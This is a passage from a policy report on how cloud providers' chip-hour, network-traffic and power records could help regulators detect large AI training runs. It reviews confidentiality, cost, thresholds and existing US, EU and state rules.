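Regulators mostly depend on developers' own figures. Ansari found that neither the EU, the US nor the UK had an independent technical way to check them. Regular reports from cloud providers would give the regulator a second figure to compare with the developer's, or a figure to use when the developer reports nothing. Reports from several providers would also let the regulator add up a customer's use across them. Heim and colleagues expect such records to help investigators trace who developed a system involved in an accident.

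A provider that voluntarily reported its customers' data could lose business to competitors that didn't. A legal duty on all large providers removes that risk within a country.

### Confidentiality

A competitor can learn something even from a bare total, since a sudden jump in chip-hours may mean that a developer has begun training a new model. A regulator's database would hold these figures for every leading developer and would be an obvious target for theft. Ansari also cites warnings that officials could misuse such information.

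Confidentiality is a fairly weak objection to reporting quarterly totals. Reporting them a few months late would remove much of their commercial value. Some of a developer's strongest competitors already have the figures, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop models. Providers' privacy policies also allow them to share some records, for example to prevent fraud or answer legally enforceable requests. Confidentiality is a much stronger objection to reporting flow records, which can reveal a model's size and layout.

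Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects honest customers best, but it relies on providers to judge their own clients. It also leaves the regulator without the totals it needs to find a training run spread over several providers, none of which sees anything suspicious.

Privacy law complicates reporting across borders. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data from the EU to the US, and Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges if US providers have to report on foreign customers. The names and identity documents behind an account are personal data, though a company's chip-hours usually are not. As one remedy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information under an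 agreement with the US.

### Cost

Taking the readings barely slows training. When Moneo's developers trained several models on 30 servers with and without the monitor, training speed changed by between −1.28% and 1.8%, which looks like ordinary variation. The monitor used at most 0.1% of each server's processor and memory. They also found that Nsight, a detailed profiling tool from NVIDIA, could lengthen the training steps of an image classifier by more than 50%. A rule limited to standard readings can avoid that slowdown, and one that requires only chip-hours needs no new readings.

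Staff time probably costs more. In the base-rate example, a provider would have to investigate about 305 innocent jobs without a filter, or two or three with one. The provider would also have to collect labelled readings for each new generation of chips. Neither Heim and colleagues nor Ansari estimates what compliance would cost a provider, so the claim that reporting is cheap is well supported only for figures already on the bill.

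Heim and colleagues worry that new duties could keep small providers out of the market and strengthen the largest ones. Exempting providers below a minimum size would address most of this concern. At the usual assumed speed of 400 trillion operations per second for each H100, a provider with 2,000 of them would need about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But a developer could place parts of a training run with exempt providers, so the regulator might still want a short annual report from them.

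### Customers moving abroad

Customers connect to data centres remotely, and the largest providers already have sites in many countries, so developers could rent elsewhere if one country imposed strict rules. Heim and colleagues consider some form of international agreement necessary for this reason. They suggest modelling it on the Financial Action Task Force, through which countries coordinate their rules against money laundering. They also discuss a stronger measure: the US and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted the rules. They warn that this could harm the US chip industry and would work only while the US and its allies kept their lead in chips.

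How much a developer gains by moving its work to another country depends on what the report contains. A developer is unlikely to move work that uses tens of thousands of chips just to avoid having a quarterly total reported. It might do so to protect the design of an unreleased model, or if the report could lead to a training run being stopped. Light reporting is therefore more practical than detailed monitoring for a country acting alone.

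### Thresholds that age

As training methods improve, a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Ansari describes how a developer could exploit this by training a large "teacher" model, never releasing it, and using its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Provider records would cover this case fairly well, because the provider would bill for the teacher's chip-hours whether or not the developer released the model.

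Fine-tuning is harder to cover because it typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. A threshold low enough to include it would also include a huge number of ordinary customers. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt a lot of legitimate research and business. Reporting by providers is therefore useful mainly for finding large runs, whatever the threshold.

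For large runs, a regulator can reduce the problem by separating the metric from the threshold. Providers would keep reporting accelerator-hours, and the regulator would revise the number of hours above which it asks further questions. Classifiers need more upkeep because the patterns they detect change with the chips and the design of the models. Heim and colleagues expect that providers will have to update the classifiers continually.

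### Raw readings, summaries or stored records

Sending raw readings to a regulator would be technically easy. Nine readings per chip, taken once a second on 30,000 chips, come to about 23 billion numbers a day. At four bytes each, that is 93 gigabytes a day and about nine terabytes over a 96-day run, which would fit on one large hard drive. The regulator could run its own classifier and reanalyze old data when better methods appeared. But it would need specialists to interpret the readings, and it would hold a detailed record of work, most of it outside the regulator's remit.

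A summary could give each large customer's accelerator-hours by chip type, the most accelerators it had at one time, and the speed of the links between them. The regulator could then add up each customer's use across providers and apply the chip-count filter itself. It could not tell from these figures whether a customer was training a model or whether the provider had made an arithmetic error.

Records kept for inspection fill part of that gap. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could see general usage data on request, while the provider keeps the details confidential unless an enforcement or court case requires them. They compare these checks with tax audits, which examine selected returns. Readings taken once a second during a very large run take up nine terabytes, so storing them is no obstacle, though flow records may take up much more.

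The provider has to take readings often enough from the start and keep them long enough that they are still available if suspicions arise later. If the regulator doubts the provider's honesty, it could require a fingerprint of each day's records, made at the time. This would reveal later changes to the records, but not readings that were false to begin with.

Summaries and stored records may both reveal a training run too late. A 96-day run could be nearly over before the first quarterly summary arrived, and the developer could have copied the finished model elsewhere by the time an inspector asked for the details. A provider learns of the order much earlier, when the customer reserves the chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that, before giving access, the provider could ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. This works for customers who declare a training run, but if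 a customer says it plans only inference, the provider would have to monitor the job from its start.

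## What regulators have required or proposed

American and European officials have already written rules relevant to data transfer, GPU counts and power draw, though mostly for purposes other than detecting AI training. Some set thresholds for computing capacity, and others collect figures on the electricity and data entering data centres. These rules are good evidence of what a government can require of companies that own the hardware.

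### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

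- Its machines stood in a single data centre.
- Network links faster than 100 gigabits per second joined them "transitively", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of such links ran between them.
- It had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The speed condition amounts to a chip count, but the order named neither a chip nor a number format. For NVIDIA's H100, the two common formats give:

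16-bit: 10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (2,000 × 10^12) ≈ 50,000 H100s

NVIDIA also advertises speeds with "sparsity", a feature that skips half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Counting those speeds would halve both results again. At the 4-bit speed NVIDIA claims for its Rubin chip, 2,000 chips would be enough. An owner could argue that the 4-bit speed is not "for training AI" because nobody trains whole models with 4-bit numbers, but the order did not specify whether that speed counts.

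The thresholds also allowed a developer to train a reportable model on a cluster that was too small to be reportable. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just large enough to be reportable would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster of 30,000 H100s has less than a third of the reportable speed with 16-bit numbers, but could finish the same run in about 98 days. Its owner would have had nothing to report, and the government would have depended on the developer to disclose the run.

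The network condition is based on the links' installed speed, which is the same whether they carry gradients, users' questions or no data. The order did not require traffic or power readings.

A developer could also choose slower links to stay outside the definition. In the Llama example, exchanging gradients at 100 gigabits per second would take about one second per update instead of a quarter of a second. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with computing, this would lengthen a 6.2-second step by only about 13%. The actual slowdown would be larger because slower links would also delay the intermediate results that pass between servers. A developer with a strong reason to hide might still accept it.

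For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. A hundred accelerators at the usual 400 trillion operations per second would reach it in 29 days. Thousands of ordinary customers rent that much, and chip counts, traffic and power draw don't show what kind of data a customer trains on, so a provider could apply the threshold only by asking its customers.

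### Quarterly notices to the Commerce Department

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they planned to conduct a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a large cluster within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about their plans, security and safety tests, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

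BIS settled some of the order's ambiguities. It specified speeds without sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as in the rule of six operations per parameter per token. It defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it still did not specify a number format, and it did not say whether to count calculations that a developer repeats to save memory.

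The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster must be in a single data centre, so fast links between buildings could make a whole campus one cluster. But it raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second, which made evasion easier, because the Llama gradient exchange would lengthen each step by less than 2% over links just below that speed. It was unclear whether the minimum applied to each network card or to a whole server. A server with eight cards of 200 gigabits per second each would fall below the minimum if measured by card but exceed it if measured as a whole.

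A cloud provider would have had to report a cluster it owned, but not who rented it or for how long. The company that conducted a training run would have had to report the run. BIS would therefore have known where the large clusters were and what developers said about their plans, but it would have had no provider records linking those plans to the clusters.

BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is at least 333 hours per company, probably because the reports include questions about safety and security. A report limited to chip-hours should take far less time.

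The power to demand such reports came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president obtain information by regulation or subpoena, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS had already used the act in January 2024 to survey companies it believed were developing or planning very large models. That survey is the strongest American precedent for compulsory reports on AI computing, because companies had to respond.

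The Act, however, is meant to support the national defence, including through studies of what American industry can supply. BIS spent much of its proposal explaining how AI models improve military equipment and why the government needs to know whether they are reliable. A rule meant mainly to catch undeclared training would be harder to justify on those grounds. Congress also has to renew this part of the Act periodically. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so any new rule would depend on a later renewal.

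BIS did not finalize the proposal under Biden. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Two months later, Trump rescinded the instruction on which BIS had based it.

### Reports on foreign customers

A separate instruction in Order 14110 covered cloud providers and came much closer to the reporting considered here. Commerce was to propose that American providers report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report had to at least identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to send the same information to the provider, which would pass it to Commerce.

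Until Commerce defined these models, the instruction covered only training runs that used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster meeting the order's definition. A foreign customer training for 98 days on 30,000 H100s would have exceeded 10^26 operations, but the cluster would not have met the definition, so the provider would not have had to report the run. A new rule could avoid this gap by using total computation alone.

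The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024. A provider would have had 15 days to report a training run after learning of it. The report would have included an estimate of the number of operations, the dates and the main type of AI chip. The proposal relied on what providers knew and did not require them to look for training in power or traffic readings.

A rule that requires providers to report only what they know can discourage them from monitoring. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. Under that standard, a provider whose classifier flagged a customer's job might already know enough to have a duty to report it, while a provider that never ran a classifier would not. Regulators who want providers to monitor jobs therefore have to require monitoring.

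The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign persons during a declared emergency. Commerce could not have used the act to require reports on American customers, who include most of the largest developers. It had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded the order. That rescission did not cover an earlier order, from January 2021, on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers.

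Export controls could also be used to require reporting. US rules require a licence to ship advanced chips to some countries, but renting the use of a chip over the internet generally does not count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such access too. Commerce could then make regular reports of chip-hours a condition of a licence. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. It too concerns only foreign users.

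### Laws that bind developers

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have placed duties on cloud providers for all their customers, foreign or not. It copied the order's figures of 100 gigabits and 10^20 operations per second to define a computing cluster. The operator of a cluster had to act whenever a customer used enough computing resources to train a model covered by the bill, which meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It had to:

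- identify the customer and record how the customer paid
- ask about the business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's work promptly

The bill's trigger was computing capacity, so a provider could have applied it using billing records alone, as with the chip-count filter. The provider would then have had to judge whether the customer meant to train a model, which it could have done by asking. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how people used them.

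California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the duties on cluster operators. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also places its duties on large developers. Under both laws, developers must add up their own computation, and the state doesn't receive cloud providers' records to check the total against.

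The EU AI Act also binds developers, which it calls "providers" (not to be confused with cloud providers). It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer's technical documentation must include the number of operations used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

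Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 let developers estimate training computation either by counting six operations per parameter per token or by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. European law therefore already has an official formula for estimating the size of a training run from a GPU count. If cloud providers had to report chips and hours, the Commission would have an independent source for those two terms, and it could take peak speed from a data sheet. The developer's utilisation figure would remain hard to check.

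### Europe's yearly data-centre reports

The EU also collects data from the buildings' owners. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires annual reports from data centres whose computing equipment has a total rated power of at least 500 kilowatts. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 May, so work done in January may not appear for 16 months.

The operator reports the year's total energy use and the part that went to computing equipment. It also reports the capacity of its outside connections and the total data that entered and left the computer room during the year, but not the traffic between accelerators inside the room.

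The reported totals can be small. The telecoms company Verizon (2026) disclosed that a French site took in 0.00017 exabytes, or 170 terabytes, of data in a year. In the Llama example, the 128 chips that hold one copy of the model would send that much gradient data to other copies in about 11 minutes.

Yearly traffic combined with energy use might still give a weak hint of training, because a site with very high electricity use and almost no outside traffic is more likely to be training a model than running a chatbot. Fifteen trillion training tokens, stored at 17 bits each, take up about 32 terabytes, less than a fifth of what the Verizon site received. By contrast, 30,000 accelerators generating text for the public at the rate in Scher and Thiergart's example would send out about 12,000 terabytes a year, including packaging.

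The hint is easy to lose because a training site may regularly copy saved versions of its model elsewhere, and because the report combines the traffic of a commercial data centre's many customers. Even if the contrast were still visible, a regulator would see it long after most training runs had ended.

The energy figures are more useful for ruling sites out. A run of 10^26 operations needs at least 14 million H100-hours, which would use about 14 gigawatt-hours at the power draw measured at Brookhaven. A site whose computing equipment used less than that in a year could not have completed such a run on H100s within the year. For chips twice as efficient, the threshold would be about 7 gigawatt-hours.

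The scheme asks for the capacity of servers but not the number of accelerators. The capacity measure comes from a general server benchmark, and operators may estimate it from a table of ordinary processors. Verizon entered "N/A" for server capacity. In buildings where customers install their own servers, the operator may collect figures through an anonymous system, which would make it harder to connect unusual energy use to a customer.

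Confidentiality limits who could use the reports. The Commission sees every site's figures and each member state sees those for its own territory, but both must keep the site figures secret and publish only totals. A draft label from the European Commission (2026) would show a data centre's name, operator, location and efficiency grades, none of which helps to identify training. Denmark's version of the rules (Retsinformation) exempts sites used only for defence and civil protection. This gap would matter more for detecting training than for energy statistics.

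### American energy surveys

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, first tried to survey computing sites in early 2024, during the cryptocurrency boom. It used an emergency procedure to collect data from cryptocurrency miners, who run large numbers of computers around the clock. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) traces the agency's powers to laws from the 1970s, when the US faced energy shortages. One of them, the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, lets the government require information from businesses engaged in "major energy consumption".

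The reporter Kearney writes that miners sued, claiming that EIA's survey was rushed and invasive, and that the survey stopped. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024) had invited public comments on whether the form was necessary and how much work it would cause, but the agency had already begun collecting answers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed survey, take comments and obtain approval before it makes anyone respond. Skipping those steps gave the miners a strong case, but there was no ruling that the government may not ask for such data.

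The agency has been more careful with data centres. In March 2026 it announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies running data centres. EIA (2026) explained in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the approval it was using allowed only voluntary questions. The pilots asked about yearly electricity use, on-site power generation, cooling and servers. The agency planned to use the results to design a mandatory national survey.

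The EIA's proposed national survey opened for public comment on 27 November 2026, and comments close on 26 January 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes a yearly form, EIA-872, for data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity. About 1,400 sites would respond, and each response would take just under nine hours. The notice did not list the questions or specify whether answers would be compulsory.

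An AI regulator probably could not use the survey answers, even if they were informative. The EIA would collect them under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, which forbids agencies to use a company's answers for regulation or law enforcement. This restriction helps persuade companies to answer honestly, but it also prevents a statistical survey from later being used to find training runs unless Congress changes the law.

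Congress was also considering broader measures, including the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would direct the EIA to measure data centres' electricity use (Aldern, *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*). According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, Congress passed the act on 1 December 2026, and the act would add computing sites to a form that electric utilities already file.

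Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, describes a separate House bill with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report energy use and ownership. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) covers another, H.R. 9183, which would require yearly environmental reports from AI sites above 50 megawatts. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a July 2025 order, aims to speed up permits for AI sites above 100 megawatts. Neither the order nor H.R. 9183 distinguishes sites that train models from sites that run them. Energy officials need to know how much power a site uses, and they don't need to separate training from inference to do that.

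Texas has gone further than the federal government. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres until the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had audited more than 400 projects. TPR's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the audit's survey had over 250 questions, including some on ownership and controlling interests. A regulator would need that ownership information to link related customers. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, expected companies to find the survey very intrusive and thought it might deter some from building in Texas.

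KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) gives a 95% response rate to ERCOT's request, but only six projects had agreed by 3 December to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. The companies had a strong incentive to cooperate because they wanted connections to the grid. Their reluctance to allow publication, despite the high response rate, is good evidence that they are more concerned about confidentiality than about the work of reporting.

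The size limits in these schemes vary by a factor of 200. The table converts them into numbers of accelerators at 1,800 watts each, the capacity per GPU at Meta's 150-megawatt site. It assumes each accelerator achieves 900 trillion operations per second, or 40% of a B300's 16-bit peak. The conversion is rough because the EU and EIA limits cover only computing equipment.

| Scheme | Size limit | Accelerators | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
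|---|---|---|---|
| EU yearly reports | 0.5 MW | 280 | 13 years |
| Proposed EIA survey | 1 MW | 560 | 6 years |
| Texas audit, medium sites | 25 MW | 14,000 | 93 days |
| H.R. 9183 | 50 MW | 28,000 | 46 days |
| Texas audit, large sites | 75 MW | 42,000 | 31 days |
| Federal permitting order | 100 MW | 56,000 | 23 days |

A site just below the 50-megawatt limit could train a model above the American threshold in under seven weeks. The EU and EIA schemes have lower limits and would miss almost no relevant sites, because a site too small to report would need about 15 months to reach even the EU's own threshold of 10^25 operations.

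### Legal power to require GPU counts

The January 2024 survey is a direct American precedent for reporting accelerator counts, since the same law applies to any company that owns or rents accelerators. Neither the order nor the BIS proposal included a requirement for providers to report chip-hours by customer, so a new rule would have to add one. It would also need a fixed conversion between chip types and a definition that includes companies using their own chips.

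US privacy law is another obstacle. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that sell computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government unless there is a legal demand, the customer consents or another exception applies. A provider that voluntarily reported customers' chip-hours would therefore risk violating the Act. The safest basis for reporting is a new statute that expressly requires it and sets out how officials may use the reports.

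BIS could check the GPU counts if it kept its power to inspect books and premises. It could compare them with sales records from chipmakers, which have no stake in hiding a customer's training run. It could also compare them with developers' own notices if the law let agencies exchange them. The Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of what companies submit, so sharing with a state such as California, or with the EU, would probably need separate authority.

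The EU energy-efficiency directive that requires the yearly reports is meant to promote sustainability. Adding accelerators to the server figures might serve that purpose, because they use most of the electricity at an AI site. Reporting chip-hours by customer would not serve that purpose and would need separate legislation. The Commission's AI Office would be the obvious body to check such reports, since it already receives developers' notices.

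### Legal power over traffic and power readings

No rule described here has required measurements of the traffic between accelerators. The closest figures are the link speeds in Executive Order 14110 and the EU's totals for data entering and leaving the computer room. A rule on link speeds would only need to specify clearly where the speed is measured, and an inspector could check the reported speed against purchase records and the equipment.

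A rule on traffic would also have to set how often providers take readings and how long they keep them. EU operators already have to record which measurement points and devices they used and keep those records for ten years, which would be a sensible model. But hardly anyone outside the provider could check the traffic readings, because the provider owns the whole network between a customer's servers. Power readings are easier to check because an electricity company meters the site independently. To check traffic, a regulator would need its own engineers, or accredited auditors, with access to the switches.

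Flow records raise a harder legal question because they describe a customer's work in detail. A government that wanted to collect them routinely would have to explain why a narrower demand, such as access during an investigation, was not enough. The texts from 2023 and 2024 offer little help because they cover the size of clusters but not customers' network activity.

Governments have ample authority to collect yearly totals of electricity use, and utilities can confirm them from their own meters. This check is weaker for sites with their own gas turbines, which may draw little from the grid. The EIA asked about on-site generation in its pilots partly for this reason.

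The legal authority to require fast readings is less clear. Detecting training takes a meter that records at least twice a second, and none of the energy schemes requires anything close to that. Grid reliability law is the best candidate. The Federal Power Act lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approve binding standards for users of the high-voltage grid as well as for power companies. One standard already requires certain large power plants and grid connections to have recorders that log electrical conditions at least 30 times a second, so that engineers can study disturbances.

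商傳媒 reports that the body that drafts these standards has proposed new ones for computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. If the new standards required similar recorders, grid engineers, who already worry about power swings, would have data sampled often enough to show the rhythm of a training run. But the 50-megawatt threshold would exclude some sites that could complete a 10^26-operation training run in seven weeks.

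An AI regulator would still need permission to use the power readings. Officials collect them to keep the grid stable, and companies may resist disclosure or install batteries to mask their power draw if the same data can trigger an investigation into their models. A statute could require the grid operator to pass on only an alert that a site's power draw showed a persistent pattern typical of training. The regulator would then have to ask the provider who ran the job. Grid operators have the engineers to check the meters, but checking the detector would take someone with labelled readings from real AI sites.
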